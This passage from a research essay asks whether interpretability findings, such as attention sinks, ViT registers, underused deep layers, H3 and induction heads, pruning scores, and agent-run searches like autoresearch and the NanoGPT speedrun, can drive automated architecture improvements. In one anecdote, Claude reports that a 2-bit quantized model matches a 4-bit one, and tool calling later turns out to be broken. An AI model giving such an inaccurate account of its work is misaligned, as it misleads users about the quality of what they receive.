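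Interpretability and ordinary engineering both contributed to this case. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues used gates to remove extreme values that make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision. Qiu, Wang and colleagues tried more than 30 variants, then analysed why the best one worked. A script could have measured where the attention went, and an automated search could have tried the variants without anyone knowing about sinks. An agent might also have worked out from the formula that heads need a way to do nothing. That would be hard to test now, because agents learn from published papers that contain the answer.

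### Background patches as scratch space

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and processes each one as a token. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the University of Grenoble found that some of these models were using patches of plain background for another purpose. They noticed because LOST, a tool that finds objects in images from a model's internal features, had worked well with the image model DINO but did no better with the generally stronger DINOv2 than with ordinary models.

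*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had values roughly ten times as large as the rest, mostly where a patch looked like its neighbours. These unusual tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

The researchers then trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to test what information the tokens held. A probe identified the patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8% of the time from an unusual one. The unusual tokens held far more information about the image as a whole. From a single unusual token, a probe identified the model of an aircraft 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% from a single normal token.

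Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image, losing what the patches had originally contained. They therefore added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end, and the unusual patch tokens disappeared.

| Model | Image classification, before → after | Finding objects with LOST, before → after |
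|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

How much capacity the original design had misallocated depends on the task. Changing the design brought almost no gain in classification, but a very large gain in finding objects in two of the three models. An agent that measured only the training loss could easily have missed that gain.

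Later work still used registers but questioned the explanation for why they help. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to add registers to an already trained model by moving the activations of certain "register neurons" onto an extra token. It also reports that a single token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers, which suggests that the main function of registers may be to hold large activations. If so, they resemble the sinks in language models more than a store of information. Of these cases, this one is closest to what the agents would have to do, because knowing what particular neurons did led to a change that needed no retraining.

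Registers have since become a standard option. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes models with registers as matching or exceeding the accuracy of models without them, despite possible trade-offs. *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four registers by default, which add only 1,536 parameters to the 22 million in its small version.

The discovery began as ordinary debugging and continued with interpretability methods. An agent could have measured the tokens and trained the probes, but it would have been less likely to start the investigation, because labelling DINOv2's neurons one by one wouldn't have shown that LOST performed badly. The remedy might have been easier to find than the problem, since a 2020 paper on translation had already proposed extra memory tokens.

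### Deep layers that change little

Engineers can often remove deep layers without much effect on exam scores, as the previous section described. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). Nearly half of the layers in Qwen3-8B scored below 0.2.

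Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what the later layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B as it solved maths problems. They skipped a layer while the model processed the earlier part of a text and checked whether this changed its computation on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half made almost no difference, so those layers don't seem to produce intermediate results that later tokens use. But skipping one of them at the current token harmed the prediction about as much as skipping an early layer.

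Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of the model mostly refines next-token probabilities. Harder problems didn't make the model rely more on its later layers. The researchers also tried to predict the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

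This seems wasteful to them because only the few most probable tokens matter in practice. But the loss depends on the exact probability of the right token, so refining probabilities may be a good use of layers for lowering the loss. Whether half of the model is misallocated again depends on the metric and on what else those layers could have learned.

Sun, Song and colleagues attribute the weak effect of later layers to where models apply normalization. Most models normalize each layer's input but not its output, so the residual stream grows with depth. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others. After l layers, the stream has length √l. Layer 4's contribution is then half as long as the stream, but layer 64's is only an eighth as long, so layer 64 can change the stream's direction only slightly.

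One remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the rescaled input of layer l by 1/√l. This lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7 in a 1-billion-parameter model and loss from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing deep layers did more damage in a small model trained with the scaling than in one trained without it, which suggests that the scaling made those layers more useful.

The gain at 7 billion parameters is surprisingly large for a change that adds no parameters. By the same rough rule, it matches the gain from using more than four times the training compute. But the model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, so the gain might be smaller in a full training run. The remedy also didn't transfer directly to a vision transformer. Scaling in the place that worked best for language models lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 66.4%, while scaling after each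 attention and MLP block raised it to 68.8%.

It is also unclear why LayerNorm Scaling should make deep layers more useful. In the example above, if each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 64's contribution falls from 12.5% of the stream's length to about 6%. Training may compensate for this, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no sign that it did. In its experiments, LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers, while models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their later layers more.

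*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares designs with up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate for each. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas the standard design kept improving up to 256. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping what layers add to it, had the lowest loss at every depth. Some developers have adopted LayerNorm Scaling, including in *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models. *IMU-1* suggests that it may help more at greater depth, the opposite of what *LayerRoPE* found.

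The cause is also uncertain. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) finds underused depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks, but proposes no remedy. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varies only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and finds that layers were less effective in the deeper models. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the training task may contribute. When they trained small models on maths problems without requiring them to predict the questions, the models used more of their layers to work out the answers.

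*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a different interpretation. It finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors:

loss ≈ a + c / depth

Here a is the part of the loss that depth doesn't affect, and c is a constant. Doubling the number of layers halves the second term, so layers that look like near-copies still lower the loss. The paper still suggests that a design might be more efficient if it made layers build on one another's results.

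Researchers first noticed the problem while pruning models, and interpretability methods later showed it in more detail. LayerNorm Scaling came from a mathematical analysis of how the residual stream grows, not from a description of what any layer does. Agents could easily have made the measurements. But damping the layers, widening the stream, adding layers gradually and changing the training task are all fixes compatible with those measurements, and an agent would have to train models to find out which works best.

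### A retrained image model

In the most recent case, described in Cammarata's essay of October 2026, the better design came before the discovery. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. With the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

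According to Cammarata, problems in the original architecture made its later layers "overflow". When Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons through training, they seemed to grow into related areas rather than pick up concepts at random. So poor legibility may have been a symptom of a layer that had learned badly.

If that is right, agents could use labels to find layers whose neurons are unusually hard to describe, where the architecture may be misallocating capacity. But the announcement of the result gives no accuracy figure for either version of InceptionV1, so it doesn't show how much better the new model is at recognising images. It describes the changes only as ordinary improvements. The measured gain is in legibility, which doesn't by itself make a model cheaper or more accurate.

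Poor legibility can have other causes, including the weak tools that Cammarata blames in the same essay. An agent that couldn't describe a neuron would have to rule out its own limitations before blaming the architecture.

A layer can also be legible but the wrong size. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly legible. Small versions had neurons for general concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. As with the place-name neurons in the second section, correct labels wouldn't show whether the extra car neurons improved the model enough to justify their parameters.

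Cammarata used interpretability to study the retrained model, but the architectural changes came from ordinary work on making networks train better. An agent could have retrained InceptionV1 with those changes and labelled the results. A company could test whether legibility is a useful guide to better designs by training many designs on the same budget, having agents label their neurons, and checking whether the more legible models also have lower loss. Even if they did, to be useful the labels would have to predict the loss better than a short training run does, because measuring the loss directly takes less compute than labelling every neuron.

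## What it takes to act on a finding without human insight

The third premise is that a finding can become a working change without human insight. In almost every case in the previous section, a person chose the change. More generally, current interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action, according to Barez in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford.

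Up to seven steps separate a finding from a change. The table shows what they involve for two very different changes.

| Step | Deleting a dead neuron | Replacing the mechanism a model uses to recall earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Count the neuron's activations | Notice that one kind of model predicts text worse than another |
| Diagnose the cause | Not needed | Work out which ability the worse model lacks |
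| Propose a change | Delete the neuron | Design a layer that has the ability |
| Implement it | Remove the neuron's weights | Write the code for the new layer |
| Measure it | Compare the loss with and without the neuron | Train models with the old layer and the new one |
| Confirm it at scale | Repeat on much more text | Train much larger models |
| Fit it to hardware | Delete neurons in convenient numbers | Write a program that runs the layer fast on a chip |

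A script can do everything in the middle column. In a research agenda, Barez proposes an agent for part of the harder work. The agent would turn a complaint about a model into a hypothesis, find the components responsible, compare several ways of editing them, apply the one with the fewest side effects and check the result. In the main example, a doctor notices that a model has wrongly assumed a patient lacks iron, so a person still detects the error and supplies much of the diagnosis. The agenda is a plan without results, and its agent would repair finished models rather than design new ones.

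### From induction heads to H3

The clearest case of an interpretability finding leading to a new architecture is H3, a layer that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, designed as a cheaper alternative to attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, the state x, and updates it with each new token u:

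xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here y is the output, and A, B, C and D are learned and stay the same for every token. These models handled long texts efficiently but predicted language worse than transformers.

The diagnosis came from Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came next. Olsson and colleagues had argued that this ability accounts for most of a transformer's skill at picking up patterns from its prompt. Fu and colleagues took two small tests from that work. In the first, a model reads 30 tokens and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

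They ran the tests on two-layer models, then trained language models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Type of layer | Marker test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
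| Gated State Spaces, plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3, plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

From the older models' failures, Fu and colleagues inferred that state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering what followed a particular token, and comparing tokens across a text. They designed H3 to have both. It makes three versions of its input, Q, K and V, and combines them using two state-space models (SSMs):

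output = Q × SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) × V)

In the example, when the layer reads "2", the shift SSM still holds the previous token, "a". The inner multiplication lets "2" through because it followed "a". The diagonal SSM then stores "2" for the rest of the text, and the outer multiplication releases it when "a" appears again.

H3 closed most of the gap in perplexity, but the table also shows two weaknesses in the diagnosis. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tests but had worse perplexity, so the tests didn't rank the older designs correctly. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces also shrank from 3.0 points of perplexity to 0.2 once the models had two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's success came from keeping those layers, which someone could have tried without knowing about induction heads.

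Fu and colleagues tested the hybrid at up to 2.7 billion parameters. At that size, its perplexity on the Pile, a standard collection of text, was 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an existing transformer of the same size. They did not train their own transformer at that size, so part of the difference may come from the training rather than the architecture.

### A test that was too easy

A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (*Zoology*, 2023) trained H3 and several related designs under the same conditions as transformers. H3 still had a higher perplexity than the transformer, 12.06 against 11.01, although it had a third more parameters.

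To find out why, they separated the tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text. If "Tim Rice" has already appeared, for example, the next "Tim" makes "Rice" likely. Only 6.4% of tokens were of this kind, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the alternatives. On these tokens, H3 had a perplexity of 6.75 and attention had 2.16. Even a 70-million-parameter transformer recalled better than a 1.4-billion-parameter model similar to H3.

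The missing ability was still recall, which H3 had seemed to master in earlier tests. Those tests had one question per text, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues built a harder test with several questions per text. To pass it, H3-type models had to be larger when the text was longer, while attention models did not.

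They traced the weakness to the fixed way these models combine tokens. Adding an operation that depends on the text to fewer than 10% of layers gave them lower perplexity than the transformer. One such hybrid closed 97.4% of the gap, while its computation still grew more slowly with text length than that of full attention.

This history shows a risk of using agents that work towards a score. Thousands of agents searching for layers that passed the original tests could have stopped at H3, which scored almost 100%, unless they had a reason to distrust the tests. The better diagnosis, however, did not require labels for any neuron. A system could probably have found the problem by sorting tokens in a few hundred ways and comparing two models' losses on each group, provided that repeated phrases were among the groups.

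### What became of the architecture

*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to retrieve information by content while applying the same fixed update rule to every token. The next generation, starting with Mamba, made the update depend on the token, so the model could selectively store or forget information.

Descendants of this line are now in many leading models, usually alongside attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 publicly documented model releases. Designs that mix different kinds of attention or memory made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. Among 11 of the strongest open models in September 2026, five, including Kimi K3, combined layers that keep a fixed-size state with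 layers that look up individual tokens. All 11 still had layers that look up tokens.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the popularity of these designs doesn't show that they work better, but a direct comparison favours them. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports training three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used for each token. The model with attention in every layer averaged 49.9% over nine benchmarks. The model with attention in every fourth layer and Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state design, in the remaining layers averaged 53.8%. Before storing something under a key, Gated DeltaNet reads what its state already holds there and writes only the correction, so repeated entries don't pile up.

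Researchers also still use small tests of single abilities. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) reports that Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on arithmetic tasks that require keeping track of a changing state. The researchers let the state take complex values, which can represent rotation, and the new model solved the tasks almost perfectly. As with H3, people chose both the tests and the fix.

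Interpretability therefore contributed a test for recall more than a lasting design. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* still treats H3 as a warning about interpretability's effect on capabilities.

### Checkerboard patterns in generated images

An earlier case needed much less work. Around 2015, many networks that generated images left a faint checkerboard pattern, most visible in strong colours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the pattern to the operation that enlarges a small image. Each point in the small image contributes to a square of pixels in the large one. If the squares are 3 pixels wide and start 2 pixels apart, they overlap unevenly. Along a line, some pixels get twice as many contributions as others, and in two dimensions, four times as many.

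A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the pattern, but networks struggled to do so. Choosing a square size divisible by the spacing helped but did not remove the problem. Enlarging the image by copying each pixel and then applying an ordinary layer worked best.

The pattern appeared in images from untrained networks with random weights, and the change removed it there too, so an agent could have tested dozens of remedies in minutes. The diagnosis required only arithmetic on the architecture, and today's models that can read images might well notice the pattern if asked to look for defects. A script that counted dead neurons would not have found it, because every part of the network was working as designed.

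Even here, one result needed judgement. A smoother method of enlarging images worked less well, and Odena and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method itself was worse or their training settings happened to favour the alternative. An agent that accepted the first comparison would have rejected the smoother method, possibly for the wrong reason.

### Why scattered zeros rarely save time

A change can also make much of a model's arithmetic unnecessary without making the model faster. Pruning methods often set the least important individual weights to zero, which leaves zeros scattered across a matrix, and chips can seldom skip multiplying by them.

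AI chips get their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. Nvidia's A100, as Fu and colleagues describe it, has matrix units that work on 16-by-16 blocks. The chip can do 312 trillion operations per second with these units and 40 trillion without them at the same precision. The chip can skip a block only if all 256 weights in it are zero. If zeros are scattered at random, the chance of that is z²⁵⁶, where z is the share of weights that are zero. At 90% zeros the chance is about two in a trillion, and even at 99% it is only 7.6%.

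A program could instead bypass the matrix units and multiply only the nonzero weights. Each operation would then be about eight times slower, so the program would be faster overall only if more than roughly 87% of the weights were zero, not counting the time needed to look up the positions of the nonzero weights. Storing those positions also takes memory. If each position takes as many bits as a weight, the compressed matrix is smaller than the original only when more than half of the weights are zero.

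Regular patterns are an exception. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can process matrices in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, at up to twice the normal speed. But the pruning method has to follow that pattern, even where it would otherwise remove three weights from one group and one from the next.

Removing a whole neuron avoids the problem, because it deletes a complete row or column from each of the expert's matrices. If an engineer deletes half of an expert's 3,072 neurons, the matrices are half the size and have no gaps, so the chip can work at its usual efficiency. But deleting only a few neurons may not help. The chip handles neurons in blocks of 16, so it needs 192 blocks for 3,072 neurons and still needs 192 after 8 are deleted. An agent could therefore find and delete a handful of dead neurons in each expert without making the model any faster.

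Removing heads also shrinks the attention matrices, but BERT ran only slightly faster with half its heads removed. Removing layers speeds up a model more reliably, because layers run one after another. Removing 8 of a model's 32 layers cuts the time per token by roughly a quarter.

A design that does more arithmetic is sometimes faster. To run H3, Fu and colleagues wrote a program that splits one long calculation into block multiplications. This takes more operations, but they can run on the matrix units, and the program made an older state-space model twice as fast on a standard test of long inputs. Lahoti and colleagues found that chips generating text with Mamba-2 spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Mamba-3 uses that idle time to do up to four times as many operations at about the same speed.

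An agent that estimated savings by counting operations would get all these cases wrong. An agent can instead run the changed model on the intended chip and time it. This adds a step but requires little extra insight, unless the change requires a new program for the chip.

### Which steps agents can already take

Detecting problems requires the least human help, because scripts find silent units and agents can examine the rest. People still decide what counts as a problem, as they did when an object-finding tool exposed DINOv2's background patches.

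Agents can also diagnose some faults, such as the damage that researchers planted in small models, but those tests have a definite fault to find. With H3, the question was what a whole class of models lacked, and the first convincing answer was incomplete.

Proposing a change is easier when the remedy already exists, as it did with registers and with the gates that reduce attention sinks. Even experts often recombine known parts. The Qwen Team combined a gate from its own earlier work with a wider residual stream, which others had published. An agent that has read the literature could plausibly have suggested the same combination.

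The first section also used a wider stream as its example of a change that could be evaluated only through training. The Qwen Team trained models with four parallel branches in place of the single stream, varying how each layer read from and wrote to the branches.

| Residual stream | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One branch | 1.617 | 50.9% |
| Four branches, fixed weights | 1.596 | 52.5% |
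| Four branches, weights that depend on the text | 1.594 | 54.5% |
| Four branches, the final gated design | 1.590 | 54.7% |

Making the weights depend on the text lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised the benchmark average by 2 points. An agent that judged changes by loss might have discarded one of the most useful changes. By contrast, enlarging the vocabulary of a table of embeddings for short word sequences kept lowering the loss after benchmark scores had stopped improving. Somebody has to decide which measure to trust, and the right choice varied within a single project.

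Training settings can also distort a comparison, as in the previous section's normalization experiments. The Qwen Team's new architecture and training algorithm together needed a higher learning rate and larger batches than before. An agent can repeat a comparison at several settings, but each repetition requires another training run.

Other problems appear only later. The Qwen Team tried removing the information about token positions from its attention layers. This made little difference in pretraining, but after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the model was much more likely to write without stopping. In another version, each layer read only the two most important of the four branches. This barely affected pretraining loss at first, but did more harm as training continued. Both changes would have looked acceptable in a short run. Confirming a result at scale therefore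 requires someone to anticipate what else might go wrong, in addition to repeating the same measurement on a larger model.

Understanding sometimes came after the improvement. The Qwen Team built the wider stream and measured a gain before it analysed what the branches were for. The analysis explained the gain by showing that one branch carried early attention outputs across many layers while the other three served nearby layers.

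### How good agents' research judgement is

Agents are probably strongest at implementation, because writing a new layer, or a faster program for an existing one, is programming. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct. The group cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

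Much of the work of making a model more efficient can also be checked automatically, because loss, memory and speed can be measured. This makes the third premise more plausible. But no single number is enough to tell whether a diagnosis is complete, or which measure to trust when two disagree.

The agents described earlier varied in this kind of judgement. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent polished the wording of a label instead of running another experiment, whereas the model that repaired a damaged copy of itself abandoned its first guesses and took more measurements. An agent that relied on its first attempt could easily accept a diagnosis as incomplete as the one behind H3.

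Finding more candidate improvements doesn't help if nobody can test them. In architecture research, an agent can run the experiments itself, so the number of ideas it can test depends on the supply of chips.

### What training experiments can replace

Agents could test many ideas by training small models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. At that rate, one of Fu and colleagues' 125-million-parameter models needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 26 hours on a single H100 chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. By this rough estimate, a thousand such experiments would take just over 1% of the chip time that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

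The Qwen Team's comparison of attention layers used 3 billion active parameters and 480 billion tokens per model, or about 6,000 chip-hours each. A thousand experiments of that size would use nearly three times as many chip-hours as training gpt-oss-120b. So agents could test ideas at small scale almost freely, but they would have to choose carefully which ones to confirm at this larger scale. The failures the Qwen Team saw late in training would not show up in the small runs.

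Trying many ideas also produces false successes. Suppose chance alone makes the measured change in loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.003. The best of a thousand useless changes will then appear to lower the loss by about 0.01, as much as adding four experts per layer actually lowered it in the previous section. Agents can catch these false successes without insight by repeating the best runs.

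Acting on a finding that calls for deletion takes no human insight. If a neuron is dead, or an expert can be removed without measurable harm, the finding already specifies the change, and an automated test can determine whether to keep it. The main risk is poorly chosen test text, such as text that leaves out rare facts.

Deciding where to use a known replacement takes little human insight. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) ranks the attention layers of a finished model by importance, keeps the top ones and converts the rest to a kind of attention that needs less compute. In an 8-billion-parameter model it keeps 9 layers and replaces 27. Tan and colleagues describe a related method that starts with low-compute layers, restores attention one layer at a time and records how much closer the model's outputs come to the original's. HydraHead works on individual heads. It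 identifies which ones retrieve information from far back in the text, keeps full attention for those and converts the others. The interpretability finding about each head determines whether it is converted, so nobody has to examine the heads one by one.

These methods depend on people having already invented the more efficient layer and decided what to measure. An agent's ability to run experiments helps a great deal when the parts are known, but it helps least when the replacement mechanism doesn't exist yet, because inventing one still takes an idea. For example, an agent in 2022 that tried mixing existing state-space layers with two attention layers would have beaten the transformer in Fu and colleagues' comparison and come within 0.2 points of perplexity of their best model, without inventing H3.

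## Whether explanation adds anything to automated search

The fourth premise fails if search without explanation, which needs only a score, would find the same improvements for the same price.

### Pruning scores that need no labels

The simplest searches only choose what to delete. Engineers who want to remove individual weights rank them by a number that a script can calculate. For a weight w that multiplies an input x, three common scores are

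magnitude = |w|

activation = |w| × ‖x‖

gradient = average of |w × g|

Here ‖x‖ is the typical size of the input over a sample of text, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. The gradient score estimates how much setting w to zero would change the loss. It averages absolute values because, in a trained model, g is positive on some texts and negative on others, so its plain average is close to zero.

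Suppose a neuron has four weights.

| Weight | Value | Typical input | Typical gradient | Magnitude score | Activation score | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| D | −0.6 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.03 |

Pruning by each score would remove a different weight. C has the lowest magnitude, but its input is so large that it contributes more to the neuron than A or B. A has the lowest activation score because its input is close to zero. B has the lowest gradient score, which means its input is strong mainly on tokens where the neuron's output hardly affects the loss.

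The scores take very little computation. Magnitude requires only the weights, activation requires running the model on some text, and the gradient score takes roughly three times as much computation as activation. Scoring every weight of gpt-oss-120b by gradient on 3 million tokens would take about as much arithmetic as one H100 does in four minutes. Labelling the neurons of a large model can cost millions of dollars.

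Gradient scores can badly underestimate the effect of a deletion, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and a deletion is a large one. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 6 to the margin for "Mary", each head has a gradient score of 0.00004. Removing one head raises the loss by about 67 times that amount, and removing both raises it far more. An engineer who had a label identifying both heads as name copiers would have a reason to test them together.

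For most deletions, though, numerical measurements have been enough. The methods described earlier for removing experts and skipping neurons used only the size of activations and router weights.

### Agents that try changes and keep what works

Correcting misallocated capacity means trying other designs, which researchers automated long before current agents existed. Early architecture search varied a model's design at random or by a process modelled on evolution, trained each version, and kept the best. This method doesn't require a theory of why a change helps. In 2021, researchers at Google used it to find that language models train faster if each neuron squares the output of its ReLU function.

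Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same principle to computer programs. A language model proposes rewrites, and automatic tests score them. METR, an evaluation organisation, mentions its use in speeding up GPU kernels, the programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A faster kernel produces the same result as the old one, so finding it doesn't require knowing what the model uses that result for.

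In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which uses a coding agent to search for improvements to the training code of a small language model. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. According to a guide from the coding-tool company Verdent, the changes reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

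Two of the finds corrected oversights in Karpathy's own code. One added a missing multiplier to the attention scores, without which attention was spread too thinly. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the attention, but multiplying both scores by 3 changes this to 95% and 5%. The other regularised the value embeddings, which are extra tables of learned numbers that feed into attention. Before this fix, nothing in training discouraged those numbers from growing too large.

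An interpretability agent could have worked out that a multiplier was missing by measuring how widely the attention was spread, but an agent that just tried multipliers would have found the same fix. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, describes another autoresearch run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. Most adjusted a single number, such as the batch size or a learning rate.

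Critics told Karpathy that companies had been doing this kind of automated search for years. Karpathy replied that the older architecture search was useless by comparison, because the new agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. Internet access also makes it harder to separate search from explanation, because an agent that reads papers can use explanations other people have found, including those from interpretability. For example, it may try an attention gate because of earlier research on attention sinks.

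A search also misses problems that its score doesn't measure. Willison (2026) describes how Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to make a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model run on a laptop. The resulting version used 4 experts per token instead of the usual 10 and stored the experts' weights at 2 bits each. Claude reported that its output was indistinguishable from that of a 4-bit version. Woods then found that the 2-bit version could no longer call tools properly and went back to 4 bits, which reduced the speed from more than 5.5 tokens per second to 4.36. An explanation of what the lost precision did might have predicted this failure, but a test of tool calling would have caught it and is much easier to write.

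### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best public record of how small improvements to training accumulate. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. They can change almost anything except the text, but they must repeat the training enough times to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% chance that luck explains the result.

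In April 2026 METR classified all 77 records up to that March by how original each idea was and where it came from. Over almost two years, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or switching to a newer software library, accounted for a 21-fold speedup. Because speedups multiply, deeper ideas accounted for only about another 1.5-fold.

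| Where the idea came from | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

Agents could import and tune known methods without any insight into the model. But the record list leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many bad ideas people had to test for each good one. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes work on a couple of dozen ideas for one record in May 2026, and most of them made things worse.

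Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents made distributed training more efficient, merged calculations into one kernel, improved how a kernel reads memory, and adjusted the training schedule. METR rated none of these contributions as deep, but noted that they look much like recent human ones. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

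The most interesting discovery by an agent was a bug that people had missed for months. An agent called Station noticed that compiled code was silently ignoring a setting named window_size. If this setting limits how far back attention can reach, as its name suggests, an interpretability agent could have caught the bug by measuring where the heads attended. But Station found it without explaining any of the model's components.

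Agents have improved quickly at this task. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents without hints recovered no more than 20% of the speedups that people had achieved. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested two agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and the better one reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990.

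The agents succeeded by tuning and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents also poorly understood how the parts of their own solutions interacted. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. Removing components from one solution and retuning it saved about 20 steps, because some components had been making it worse.

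The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a later METR study, which estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Agents that started from record 78 with budgets of up to $10,000 gained about 1% with GPT-5.5 and 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Several stronger models have appeared since these mid-2026 tests, so the results may understate what search can do now.

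### Records that began inside the model

Some speedrun records did begin with someone looking inside the model. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), written by the holder of several records, describes two. In one, a contestant ablated the MLP layers, found that the first mattered least, and removed it. The model needed more training steps, but each step was faster, saving about 1.5 seconds overall.

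The other began with a web address, stickygooeycreamychewy.com, which the model predicted perfectly the second time it appeared. The record holder traced how the model did this and learned something about how the last layer works. This led to the idea of letting attention look further back after training.

Two more records used facts about attention heads that earlier interpretability work had established. Several heads in a typical transformer only attend to the previous token, which is an inefficient way to get information from one position back. One record came from giving the speedrun model a small module that does this directly, by mixing a little of the previous token into each token, which saved about 1.5 seconds. The other came from giving each head a gate to reduce attention sinks, which saved about half a second.

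At least two of the 77 records started with an observation of the model's internals, and at least two more relied on other people's observations. We can't make a full count from the public record list because most entries give only the change, not how anyone thought of it. Entries such as "drop an attn layer" could have come from an ablation or a guess.

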